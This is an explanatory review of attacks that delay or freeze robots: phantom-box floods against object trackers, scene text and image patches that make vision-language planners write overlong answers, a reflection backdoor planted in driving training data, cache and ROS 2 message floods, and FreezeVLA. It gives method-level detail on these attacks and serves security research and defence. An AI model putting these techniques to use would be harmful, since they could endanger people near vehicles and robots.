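*TrackShield* re-measured SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful embedded board, using ByteTrack and a detector limited to 500 boxes per frame. The table gives the results for one video.

| Measurement | Clean video | Attacked video |
|---|---|---|
| Average tracks in the pool | 20.5 | 1,677.7 |
| Average tracking time | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms |
| Time within which 99% of frames finished | 41.4 ms | 190.9 ms |

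Under attack, tracking took 43 times as long and the whole pipeline about 4.5 times as long. The detector alone was already too slow for a 33-millisecond deadline, so *TrackShield* counts misses against a limit of 50 milliseconds. Every frame missed that limit under attack, compared with none in the clean video. The pool of tracks could have grown much larger, because 500 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames allow about 15,000 tracks.

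The attack had advantages that a real attacker might lack. It could change the pixels by any amount and used 220 optimisation steps for each pair of frames. In this mode, the released code maximises only the boxes' confidence and leaves out the terms for size and matching, so the attack was also simpler than the original. On six of seven videos, the pool grew between 82-fold and 201-fold. On the seventh, which started with the most tracks, it grew only 1.2-fold and total latency rose by 6%.

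BoT-SORT with re-identification did far worse. It runs an additional neural network on every box to recognise objects by how they look. The same attacked video raised its average time per frame on the Jetson from 108.6 milliseconds to 26.65 seconds. The appearance network accounts for roughly 11 seconds of this, and its work grows with the number of boxes even if the pool stays small. The result comes from one run per condition, and this tracker was too slow for video at 30 frames a second even without an attack.

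The attack also ruins the tracker's output. A common score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{GT}$$

where $FN$ is the number of real objects missed, $FP$ the number of false ones reported, $IDSW$ the number of identity switches and $GT$ the number of real objects, all summed over the frames. In 400 attacked frames with 12,075 real boxes, ByteTrack missed 8,263 of them, reported 189,508 false ones and switched identities 752 times. That is about 16.4 errors per real box, so the score fell from 57.57% to −1,544%. The fall from 57.19 to 1.08 that Gu and colleagues report, citing the same work, is closer to *TrackShield*'s result for another score, IDF1, which measures how consistently the tracker identifies objects and fell from 56.83 to 1.12.

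The tracker reported about 474 false objects in each attacked frame, compared with about three in each clean one. A program that counts objects would detect the attack immediately, but the robot may still be in danger because it has also lost more than two thirds of the real objects.

### A projector in a car park

*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea in the physical world with a projector that costs about $500. The attacker can alter only the surfaces that the projector reaches, and dividing them into strips, as SlowTrack does, would leave little room for phantoms in each frame.

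SlowPerception therefore uses the whole surface in every frame and changes the shape of the phantoms. One pattern produces wide, flat boxes and another produces tall, narrow ones. A tall box overlaps too little with a wide track to match it, so each pattern creates its own set of tracks. A looping video repeats each pattern before its tracks expire. The attack worked without exact synchronisation between the video and the camera.

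This order also keeps most phantoms out of the tracker's output, because a tracker reports an object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. In a test on digital images with SORT, the pool held about 2,400 tracks on average, but only 3.9 reached the output, compared with 13.2 under SlowTrack's order. The number of reported objects would therefore be a much weaker sign of an attack here than in the Jetson experiment, and a monitor would have to check the pool itself.

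The researchers projected the patterns during a U-turn and a left turn in a car park, and filmed them from the position of a passing car. They ran the recordings through a YOLOv5 detector and three trackers on desktop computers. Latency averaged 2.5 seconds and ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, and the pool averaged 1,918 tracks. Tracking took about 99% of the time. When the researchers adapted Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack for the projector, latency averaged only 0.25 and 0.28 seconds respectively.

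The average depends heavily on the tracker. The slowest of the three, BoostTrack+, runs an extra network on each box and took between 3.7 and 5.7 seconds. The other two averaged about 1.2 seconds.

The delays also cannot easily be used to estimate delays on an embedded computer. The Jetson took 140 milliseconds to update nearly 1,700 tracks with ByteTrack, while these desktop computers took well over a second to update slightly more tracks with SORT. The tracking software may matter more than the age or price of the GPU, especially since the matching often runs on the CPU, as it does in *TrackFlood*.

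The 97% figure often cited for SlowPerception comes from a separate simulation. Ma and colleagues added the fastest tracker's average physical latency, about 0.9 seconds, to simulated driving software, as in the earlier study. The car collided with a vehicle changing lanes in 80% of runs at 25 miles an hour and in every run at 30 and 35. In a second scenario, it failed to stop at a stop sign in every run at all three speeds. The 97% is the average of these six results, so it combines collisions with traffic violations. Because of cost and safety, the researchers did not test the full attack, from projector to brakes, on a real automated vehicle.

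The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but only approximate settings for the tracker. Patterns made for YOLOv5 did not noticeably slow pipelines that used YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Patterns made for all three detectors together delayed each pipeline by 3 to 7 seconds, which the paper presents as evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the target. But patterns made for YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 failed against YOLOv3, so the attack worked only on detectors used to create it. This agrees with the poor transfer that Monteuuis and colleagues found for attacks on NMS. The projector also needs suitable surfaces and fairly dim surroundings.

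### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors produce one box per object and need no clean-up step. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still calculate thousands of possible boxes, but they are trained to give only one box per object a high score. RT-DETR outputs a fixed list of 300 predictions. These detectors do the same amount of work whatever the image contains, so an attacker cannot slow them with phantom objects.

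*TrackFlood*, published in September 2026, shows that the extra computation falls on the tracker rather than the detector. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the attacked detectors took as long as usual but passed on many more boxes. The attack raises the confidence of false boxes and rewards those that are far apart, because false boxes in nearly the same place may become a single track instead of several.

The attacker in this study knows the detector's weights and can change the digital image between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. The attacker computes one fixed pattern per detector in advance and adds it to every frame. The researchers tested the patterns on 593 frames of driving video that they had not used to compute the patterns. They did not print or project the patterns.

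The attack is stronger when it may change each pixel more. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, move by at most 8 levels, a change that people hardly notice. At this standard budget, pipelines with ByteTrack became only 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and met every 33-millisecond deadline. *TrackFlood* uses a budget four times as large, 32/255, as a stress test. The table compares the two budgets for YOLOv10 with different trackers.

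| Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Missed deadlines | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12× | 0% | 13.15× | 100% |
| BoT-SORT without camera-motion correction | 1.57× | 0% | 8.21× | 95% |
| BoT-SORT with camera-motion correction | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |

OC-SORT begins to miss deadlines somewhere between the two perturbation budgets. At 16/255, it missed 17% of them with YOLOv10 and 69% with YOLO26, while ByteTrack still missed none with either detector.

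A larger slowdown did not always cause more missed deadlines. At 32/255 with ByteTrack, the YOLO26 pipeline became 3.1 times slower and missed no deadlines, while the RT-DETR pipeline became only 1.9 times slower but missed 26%. RT-DETR is a larger model that uses more of the 33 milliseconds on ordinary frames, so it has less time to spare.

BoT-SORT's low slowdown factors are misleading for a similar reason. Its correction for the camera's own motion takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds, however many boxes arrive. In a paired test with identical detections, the attack made the tracker 3.08 times slower without this correction and 1.23 times slower with it. The correction lowers the slowdown factor, but the robot still has to wait for both the correction and the extra matching.

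Most of the variation in slowdown comes from the number of phantom boxes the attack can produce. With YOLOv10, the average rose from about 6 boxes per clean frame to 65 at 16/255 and 238 at 32/255. With YOLO26, it levelled off at just under 100, and the slowdown levelled off too. Busy scenes made the attack stronger, and the slowdown also depended on which pattern the optimisation found. For RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255, separate experiments in the paper gave total slowdowns between 1.05 and 1.22, partly because they used different patterns and sets of frames.

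At the smaller budget, few extra tracks built up. In one video, the pool grew from about 4 tracks to between 10 and 17, and tracking time rose from 0.8 milliseconds to at most 3 milliseconds. On the same type of board, SlowTrack filled the pool with nearly 1,700 tracks when it could change pixels without limit. The two experiments also used different detectors and videos, and SlowTrack computed new changes for each pair of frames. Even so, the gap suggests a tracker's memory becomes a serious problem only when the attacker can keep producing many convincing phantoms.

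Many of TrackFlood's phantoms belong to classes that do not matter on a road, such as chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. A delivery robot that discards these classes before tracking would avoid part of the extra work. The researchers did not test how much work this would save, or whether an attacker could produce only pedestrians and cars. A household robot could discard fewer classes because it needs to track chairs.

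## Making a language-based planner answer at length

Phantom objects slow a tracker by giving it more items to compare. In a vision-language model (VLM) that plans a robot's next move, the slow step is writing the answer, so an attacker can delay the plan by getting the model to write far more than the robot needs.

### Time grows with every token

A VLM first reads the image and the question together, and then writes its answer one token at a time. It has to run its language network again for every token, because each choice depends on the text so far. The answer ends when the model chooses a special stop token or when the software cuts it off at a configured limit. The total time is roughly

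$$T \approx T_0 + nt$$

where $T_0$ is the start-up time for reading the input, $n$ the number of tokens in the answer and $t$ the time per token. In practice, later tokens take slightly longer because the model has more text to refer back to.

Han and colleagues slowed VLMs with text placed in road scenes, and their timings fit this formula closely. With four different texts in the same image, the answers ran to 115, 177, 392 and 714 tokens and took 8.2, 12.4, 26.8 and 47.7 seconds. These timings correspond to a start-up time of about 0.6 seconds plus 0.066 seconds per token.

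If the software stops every answer at $N$ tokens, an attack that lengthens the answer can slow the model by at most

$$F_{\max} = \frac{T_0 + Nt}{T_0 + nt} \le \frac{N}{n}$$

When the start-up time is short, the largest possible slowdown is therefore close to the limit divided by the normal length.

NVIDIA measured about 19 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the Jetson Orin Nano Super, one of its smaller boards. Suppose a planner running at that speed takes half a second to read its input and normally answers in 20 tokens, about one sentence. Its response then takes about 1.6 seconds in total. If an attack makes the model write until it reaches a limit of 512 tokens, the response takes 27.4 seconds, about 18 times as long. With a limit of 64 tokens, the response would take at most 3.9 seconds under the same attack.

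Gu and colleagues point out that a large slowdown factor may come as much from a high limit on output length as from a clever attack. They cite a study of public translation models in which 1,370 of 1,455 had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

### Scene text that triggers overthinking

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When this reasoning becomes much longer than the question needs, researchers call it overthinking. Han and colleagues looked for text that would cause overthinking when a robot's camera captured it on a sign, poster or screen.

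The attacker cannot change the model, its instructions or the rest of the scene. The attacker's text has to be readable and look plausible in its surroundings. The robot's instructions specify a one-sentence driving decision, so a long answer clearly departs from the task.

The search for effective texts had three stages:

1. A language model wrote short candidate texts of several kinds, such as calculations, planning problems and moral dilemmas. The researchers put 1,500 of them into road scenes and compared the length of each answer with the length without the text. They then identified words that were common at the start of the longest answers and rare at the start of the shortest.
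2. A genetic algorithm recombined parts of the most effective texts. To save time, it usually generated only the first 32 tokens of an answer and scored them by the words from the first stage. It ran the model to the end for only a few candidates in each round.
3. The researchers tested the four best texts on new scenes and on models that had played no part in the search.

The shortcut in the second stage saved time because effective texts are slow to test. A full answer could take more than 80 seconds, while the first 32 tokens took about 3 seconds. Across 3,000 full runs, ranking the texts by early words agreed fairly well with ranking them by actual delay (correlation 0.73).

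One example suggests why the final texts work. In it, the model kept switching between the image and the imaginary situation in the text, and corrected itself repeatedly before choosing an action. Length alone does not have this effect, since an unrelated paragraph of similar size changed the response time by no more than 4%. A plain request to reason step by step slowed two of the models by about a third and the other by a factor of 3.5.

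### Results on 3,000 road scenes

The main test used 3,000 road scenes and three VLMs: Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma3. The table shows the average slowdown for the weakest and strongest of the four texts, the slowdown with printed text in a separate test, and the added delay that 5% of attacked samples exceeded in the main test.

| Model | Slowdown, weakest to strongest text | Slowdown with printed text | Added delay exceeded in 5% of samples |
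|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24× | 4.74× | 29.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11× | 2.06× | 69.5 s |
| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96× | 2.03× | 36.7 s |

The highest factor, 6.96, comes from Gemma3, the model on which the researchers had developed the texts, although they tested it with new scenes. On the two models not used in development, the strongest text slowed answers 2.24-fold and 3.11-fold. These figures are a better guide to what an attacker could do to a robot whose model is unknown.

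Gemma3 is also the least likely of the three to run on a small robot. The tested version has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. A Jetson Orin NX has at most 16 gigabytes of memory.

Qwen3-VL had a lower slowdown factor than Gemma3 but a much longer delay in its worst cases. The tested versions of Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL always write out their reasoning, so their ordinary answers are probably longer, which would limit the slowdown factor.

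The slowdown factors also depend heavily on the choice of scenes. In a comparison on 100 images, one of the four texts slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75, but no text averaged more than 6.96 in the larger test. The two tests also averaged their timings differently. Han and colleagues do not state their token limit, so readers cannot calculate how close these results came to the maximum slowdown that limit allows.

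All the main timings come from A100 data-centre GPUs. A smaller processor would normally take longer per token, but the four-answer example works out at only about 15 tokens a second, slower than NVIDIA's figure for the small Jetson board. NVIDIA used a compressed model and optimised software, which can matter as much as the hardware.

In the same example, the model took 8.2 seconds to answer with the unrelated paragraph in view, and that paragraph had almost no effect on its speed. A planner that needs 8 seconds for an ordinary scene is too slow to steer a car. It could only advise faster software occasionally, so a late answer would do less harm than in a braking system.

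### Printed text in front of a robot's camera

For the physical test, Han and colleagues mounted a 640-by-480-pixel camera on a small robotic vehicle, 14 centimetres above an office floor. They printed the text on an A3 sheet styled as a black-and-white regulatory sign and stood it 1.9 metres from the camera, towards the left of the view.

All three models answered more slowly, so the text remained effective after being printed and photographed. Kimi-VL's slowdown was more than twice its average with the strongest text in the main test. However, the print test used only one office scene, and the slowdown varied widely between road scenes, so the result does not establish that printed text works better than digital text.

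This experiment tested the path from the camera to the model, not a robot in motion. The scene was static, and the paper reports no collision, missed stop or late movement. It names no on-board computer and states that all experiments ran on A100 GPUs, so the model probably did not run on the vehicle. In their ethics statement, the researchers describe all the experiments as offline tests on static road images, which does not fit their account of live camera input.

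A moving robot would see the sign from changing distances and angles, and motion blur could make several sentences unreadable. But the attacker may need only one readable frame, because a VLM that has started a long answer keeps generating text after the sign has left the camera's view. An attack on a tracker, by contrast, has to keep producing phantoms.

The researchers suggest limiting time and tokens, and monitoring the start of each answer for signs of overthinking, but they tested neither defense. They also expect models that give scene text low priority, or that reason less, to be harder to slow down.

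### Images that delay the stop token

An attacker can also lengthen the answer without using readable text. At every step, a VLM assigns a probability to each possible token, including the stop token. If the stop token had the same probability $p$ at every step, a model that samples tokens from these probabilities would write $1/p$ tokens on average. Lowering $p$ from 5% to 0.5% would then lengthen the average answer from 20 tokens to 200. Real probabilities vary from step to step, but a small drop in the stop token's probability can still make the answer take much longer.

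*Verbose Images* (Kuofeng Gao and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea to large VLMs. An earlier attack, NICGSlowDown, lengthened the output of image-captioning networks. Gao's group used full knowledge of the model to alter an image so that the stop token became less likely and the text more varied. According to Gu and colleagues, the altered images made answers about eight times as long on average across four VLMs. Latency on one image collection rose about 2-fold to 24-fold, depending on the model.

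*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the attack on a partly newer set of models and found a smaller effect. Verbose Images raised latency by 84% on Qwen3-VL, 68% on InternVL3 and 54% on an older model, LLaVA. On a version of BLIP, the model family with the 24-fold result, latency rose by only 5%. The re-test limited changes to 5% of the image area, which puts an attack designed for the whole image at a disadvantage, so the smaller effect is weak evidence that newer models are more robust.

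Xing and colleagues also developed an attack that needs much less information. The attacker submits images with a fixed question and sees only the finished answers. An evolutionary search tries small patches in different places and keeps those that produce the longest answers. A second search then makes the patch less visible while keeping the answer long.

On InternVL3, the attack lengthened the average answer from about 244 tokens to 1,022, a 4.2-fold increase, and latency rose 3.9-fold. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so a better attack could have added very little. Much of the new text was repetition. About 66% of the four-token sequences in the attacked answers repeated earlier ones, compared with 8% in ordinary answers.

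The researchers also attacked three commercial services, with at most 500 queries each. Answers became 38 to 82% longer and took 1.82 to 2.29 times as long to arrive. Longer answers cannot explain the whole increase in response time. On one service, the answer was 1.38 times as long but took 2.29 times as long to arrive, although by the formula above it should have taken at most 1.38 times as long. Server load, network delay or reasoning left out of the token count may account for the rest.

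Smaller models were easier to attack. In the Qwen3-VL family, the search needed an average of 312 queries to push the 2-billion-parameter version to its limit and 1,093 for the 32-billion-parameter version. This makes robots more vulnerable, because they usually have to run small models. But the search produces a patch for one image, and a moving robot's camera hardly ever captures the same image twice. The attack is therefore better suited to online services, where the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

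### One patch for a whole driving video

A single patch that works on many scenes is a greater threat to a moving robot than one made for a single scene. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed such a patch for VLMs that take video as input. They assumed full knowledge of the model and inserted the same small square into every frame, usually in the bottom right corner, where it does not cover vehicles or traffic lights.

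The patch steers the model towards a long, repetitive text and away from an immediate "yes" or "no". It also makes the stop token less likely during the first steps. In tests, the model produced 58 tokens on average when the patch only steered it towards the long text, and 173 with the complete method. It still produced 169 without the stop-token penalty, so most of the gain came from steering it away from the short answers.

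The researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a human driver should take over. An ordinary answer could be as short as 2 tokens, but the software allowed up to 512. The largest possible increase was therefore 256-fold, and one version of the patch reached 255.7-fold. A lower limit would have prevented most of the increase.

The start-up time has a strong effect on such short answers. The table compares results for Qwen3-VL on two collections of driving videos.

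| Video collection | Tokens, clean / attacked | Time, clean / attacked | Increase in tokens | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | 2 / 395 | 0.16 s / 15.57 s | 197× | 97× |
| D²-City | 2 / 255 | 0.73 s / 10.66 s | 127× | 15× |

Each additional token takes about 0.039 seconds in both rows. The slowdown factor is much smaller on D²-City because the model spent about 0.65 seconds on start-up there, which is most of its ordinary response time. The paper reports a maximum latency increase of more than 15-fold. That number matches the 15.4 seconds added on BDDX, but the published times imply a factor of 97.

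Tang and colleagues then simulated a system that answers questions about a continuous video stream one at a time, so requests can pile up just as frames do at an overloaded tracker. The total delay of request $i$ is

$$D_i = L_i + \max(0,\; D_{i-1} - \Delta)$$

where $L_i$ is the time needed to compute the answer and $\Delta$ the interval between requests. With one request every 2 seconds and 15.6 seconds per answer, the first answer arrives after 15.6 seconds, the second 29.2 seconds after its request and the third 42.8 seconds after its request.

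If a human driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control and a hazard is 5 seconds away, the model has 2.28 seconds to warn the driver. A 15-second delay would make the warning useless, although a car with a separate emergency brake might still stop.

The patch worked well across driving datasets. With LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a patch computed on one dataset produced answers averaging 487 tokens on the other, but only 63 on general videos. The size of the effect also varied between experiments, with averages of 173, 395 and 487 tokens in three tests with Qwen3-VL and BDDX.

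The researchers inserted the patch digitally in all these tests, and they did not name the hardware they used for the timings. The patch has to replace the original pixels, because faint changes to them had no effect. A sticker on the camera's lens or housing might fill the same corner of every frame, but it would be out of focus at that distance, and the researchers did not try it. An attacker with access to the video software could avoid the focus problem by inserting the patch digitally.

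### A reflection that triggers a long answer

Another attack alters the training data. In a 2025 paper on reflection backdoors in driving VLMs, researchers added faint reflections, like those on glass or water, to some images in a driving data set and put long, irrelevant passages before the correct answers for those images. Two VLMs trained on this data behaved normally on clean images but wrote a long passage before the answer when an image contained such a reflection.

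The attacker does not need to compute anything while the robot is running, and a reflection in a windscreen would not attract much attention. The hard part is getting the altered examples into the training data. The extra text comes before the decision, so even software that reads the answer as the model writes it cannot act early.

In a September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues count this backdoor as the only true latency attack on an embodied system (a robot or vehicle that acts in the physical world). They count an attack only if its study measures or optimises computation, response time, energy or missed deadlines. Most other attacks on robot policies, such as FreezeVLA, stop or misdirect the robot without any measured increase in computation.

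The scene-text study meets this requirement. Han and colleagues measured response times and token counts and used live images from a robotic vehicle, whereas the reflection researchers used recorded driving images. The survey does not cite the scene-text study, which appeared only two months earlier, so its absence from the count looks like an oversight rather than a deliberate exclusion. Neither study measured whether a robot moved too late because its model was still writing, which would be a stricter test.

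### Which robot policies can write too much

The models in these experiments are general-purpose VLMs that answer in ordinary language. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) use a similar network but do not output sentences, so whether an attacker can delay them in this way depends on how they produce actions.

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, describes each movement with exactly seven tokens: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The software asks for seven tokens and then stops, so a misleading sign might change the tokens and send the arm the wrong way, but it cannot make the output longer. The developers reported about six actions a second on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU.

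π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, writes no tokens at all. It processes the camera images and the instruction once, then turns random numbers into a chunk of 50 actions in ten refinement steps. On an RTX 4090, this took 73 milliseconds. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, works similarly with four steps and produced 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds on an L40, a data-centre GPU. The number of steps is a setting in the software, so the camera image cannot change it. Figure's Helix passes a fixed-size list of numbers from its VLM to its fast network. The sevenfold delay considered earlier for a design of this kind would therefore need a cause other than a longer answer.

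Other designs let the length vary. π0-FAST, a variant of π0, compresses a chunk of actions into tokens, much as a file format compresses an image. Simple movements need fewer tokens than complicated ones, and a chunk typically takes 30 to 60. Its developers reported about 750 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 4090. An image that prevented the model from stopping could increase this time. If a typical chunk took 50 tokens and the limit were 256, a chunk could take up to about five times as long, or nearly 4 seconds. The overlong sequence also may not convert back into valid movements.

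Policies that reason in text are the most similar to the models in the experiments. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) extends OpenVLA so that it writes a plan, the current subtask and the positions of objects before its seven action tokens. This takes about 350 tokens per step. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an attack could make the output about 2.9 times as long. That is much less than the 256-fold maximum for yes-or-no answers, but the policy is already slow without an attack. The developers therefore proposed reusing parts of the reasoning for several steps or updating it while the robot moves.

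| Policy | Normal work per inference | Can an input lengthen it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 action tokens | No |
| π0 | One pass over the input and 10 refinement steps | No |
| GR00T N1 | One pass over the input and 4 refinement steps | No |
| π0-FAST | Typically 30–60 action tokens | In principle, up to the limit |
| Embodied chain-of-thought | About 350 tokens of text and actions | In principle, up to the limit |

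None of the attacks described here targeted these policies. A model trained to write its reasoning in a fixed format may be unaffected by a sign that disrupts a general-purpose VLM, or it may be just as vulnerable.

Robots increasingly combine both designs. π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movement in a fixed number of steps. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can also write out its reasoning before acting. In such a robot, an overlong answer would delay only the part that writes text. The arm could continue with an outdated goal, as with Helix, or stand still if its software waits for each new subtask.

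## Stopping a robot without an expensive input

A robot can respond late or fail to move even when every image and instruction takes the usual amount of computation. Another program may be using the hardware that inference needs, or the model may respond on time with an output that keeps the robot still. Limiting the number of bounding boxes, tracks or tokens doesn't help in either case.

### How one program stalls another

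A typical embedded processor has four cores. Each core has a small private cache, which is fast memory for recently used data, and all four share a larger cache. Reading from the shared cache takes a few processor cycles, while fetching data from main memory can take hundreds.

The shared cache can keep serving other requests while it waits for main memory. One small buffer tracks the data it is waiting for, and another holds modified data on its way back to memory. When either buffer fills up, the cache blocks all requests from every core, even for data it already holds. A program that keeps either buffer full can therefore delay a neural network on a different core, even though it cannot read the network's data or take its processor time.

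Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, ran up to three attacking programs beside a victim program, each on its own core. The attackers needed no special privileges and wrote to memory as fast as they could. Their follow-up, *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020), directed all the attackers' requests at one bank of main memory. Banks normally work in parallel, so crowding one of them keeps the cache blocked for longer. The table gives the largest slowdowns.

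| Year | Board | Victim program | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Raspberry Pi 3 | Synthetic, reads constantly from the shared cache | 346× |
| 2019 | Raspberry Pi 3 | Computer-vision benchmark | 81× |
| 2019 | Odroid C2 | Computer-vision benchmark | 32× |
| 2020 | Odroid XU4 | Synthetic, reads constantly from the shared cache | 111× |

The synthetic program shows the attack's worst case because it does little except use the shared cache. The vision benchmarks are closer to a robot's work, but the researchers chose small images so that the data would mostly fit in the cache. A program that rarely uses the shared cache loses much less time.

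Giving each core its own part of the cache did not prevent the slowdown. On the Raspberry Pi 3, it cut the victim's rate of failed cache lookups from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the victim ran about as slowly as before because the cores still shared the buffers. Limiting how much data each attacking core could write worked far better. A limit of 100 megabytes a second reduced the slowdown from 345-fold to 1.34-fold, and a limit of 50 megabytes a second reduced it to 1.2-fold. The limits had little effect on most ordinary programs, although some that used a lot of memory ran slower.

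### Lost frames on a Jetson

*Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2023) tested the effect of such an attack on a complete application, a head-up display for cars running on a Jetson Nano. The display needs the vehicle's position and the direction of the driver's head. Its localisation software calculates the position from camera images. The researchers fed this software recordings from a small drone at 20 images a second, so it had 50 milliseconds to process each image.

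To protect the localisation software, researchers gave it two processor cores, half of the shared cache and a higher priority than the attackers. The attackers could run only on cores that the localisation software left idle. Even so, the attacks increased the error in the estimated position by up to 4 metres, enough for an indoor drone to hit a wall.

The result was worse when the researchers also ran the head-direction network and aimed the attack at a single cache bank. The localisation software then dropped most of its frames and could not produce a trajectory. Even without an attack, the head-direction network made the position estimate less accurate, although the software processed every frame in time. A scheduler that also limited cache and GPU traffic restored the performance the researchers wanted, even under attack.

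Limits on cache bandwidth can be set for individual cache banks. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) found that, on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a similar board, an attacker slowed the victim only when both used the same bank.

### Competition for the GPU and memory

Most measurements on newer Jetson boards are of ordinary programs competing with each other. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) ran several copies of an image classifier at once on a Jetson Orin Nano. With more copies, the software spent more time starting work on the GPU and switching between CPU threads. By contrast, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) found no interference between copies of a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, on a Jetson AGX Orin, because the copies left much of the GPU unused. A robot whose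 models already fill its GPU is therefore more exposed than one with spare capacity.

On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU also share the main memory, so heavy GPU work can slow a program that runs only on the CPU. *Ripple* (2026) measured this effect on the GB10, a larger NVIDIA chip with shared memory. The average time for the CPU to fetch data from memory rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU was streaming data. A tracker that normally spends half its time waiting for memory would take about 1.6 times as long under these conditions.

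A language model rereads most of its weights from memory for each token, so an attacker who makes a VLM write a very long answer could also slow the tracker on the same board until the answer ends. The tracker would then appear to have a hardware problem, although the cause was an image given to the VLM.

### Message floods in ROS 2

A robot's programs also depend on the messages they exchange. ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, connects programs through named channels called topics. For example, a camera driver publishes images on a topic, and the detector subscribes to it. By default, ROS 2 does not check who is publishing, so any program that can reach the robot's internal network can send messages on its topics.

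An attacker can use this to push real messages out of a queue. Suppose the detector's queue keeps the ten newest images and the camera publishes 30 a second. If an attacker adds 3,000 small fake images a second, ten of them arrive every 3.3 milliseconds, and the queue drops a real image unless the detector fetches it within about that time.

The attacker can also keep a program busy. If $\lambda$ messages arrive per second and each takes $c$ seconds to handle, the program spends this share of its time on them:

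$$u = \lambda c$$

A planner that needs 5 milliseconds for each position update and receives 20 a second is busy 10% of the time. At 200 a second it has no time left. The standard single-threaded scheduler in ROS 2 reduces the harm by taking at most one message from each topic per round. It still processes messages from other topics, but each flooded topic delays them further.

The messaging software beneath ROS 2 has also had documented vulnerabilities. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of flaws in several such products. One of them, CVE-2021-38425, affected versions before 2.4.0 of Fast DDS, the default in most ROS 2 releases. An attacker could send a specially crafted packet to flood a device with unwanted traffic. The warning includes no measurements of how much this would delay a robot.

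Updating the software removes this flaw, but an attacker can still send a flood of valid messages. ROS 2 has optional security features that restrict the topics each program may publish on and require it to prove its identity. When these are on, an outsider's messages never enter the detector's queue, although the computer still has to receive and reject them. The features do not stop an attacker who has taken over a program with permission to publish. Reserving processor cores for perception keeps a flood from using up the computing time perception needs, but the Jetson Nano experiment shows that the shared cache and memory need separate limits.

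### An image that makes the robot do nothing

An attack can also stop a robot without slowing its model. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) alters a camera image so that a VLA takes no action, whatever the user asks it to do. The attack makes the model output the stop token that ends a sequence of actions or, in some VLAs, a token for doing nothing, so inference takes no longer than usual. Attacks that prolong a VLM's answer instead make the stop token less likely.

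The attacker knows the model completely but not the instruction that the user will give. An image optimised for one instruction often fails with another, so the method alternates between two searches. The inner search starts with 20 instructions and replaces words with synonyms to find the wording most likely to keep the robot moving. The outer search then changes the image to freeze the robot despite these resistant instructions. In simplified form, the attack solves

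$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\sum_{p}\;\max_{p^\star \in \text{Syn}(p)} L(x', p^\star)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $\text{Syn}(p)$ the set of rewordings of instruction $p$. $L$ is small when the model is likely to freeze. The limit $\epsilon$ on pixel changes is 4/255, half the standard budget in *TrackFlood*.

The researchers tested three VLAs on four sets of simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table shows the percentage of altered images that caused a consistent freeze. The last column gives the average for a simpler attack that uses 20 varied instructions without the inner search.

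| Model | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Average | Without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 66.0 | 82.8 | 63.7 | 80.8 | 73.3 | 70.1 |
| OpenVLA | 92.2 | 95.7 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| π0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 49.1 |

The average freeze rate across the three models was 76.2%. Most of this success came from using many instructions, since the inner search added only 2 to 11 percentage points. An attack optimised for a single instruction froze the models in 2.5 to 20.1% of cases. OpenVLA also chose inaction for 8.3% of images with random noise, so the optimisation did not cause all of its freezes.

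The π0 result needs some caution because the paper describes π0 as ending its actions with a stop token. That description fits the π0-FAST variant better than the original π0, which generates no tokens.

Wang and colleagues argue that an attack that freezes the robot is more persistent than one that misdirects its arm, because a moving arm often changes the camera's view and so weakens the attack, while the view stays the same when the robot is still. They did not test this on a physical robot, where a passing person or a change in the light would alter the image. The attacker would need access to the digital image between the camera and the model.

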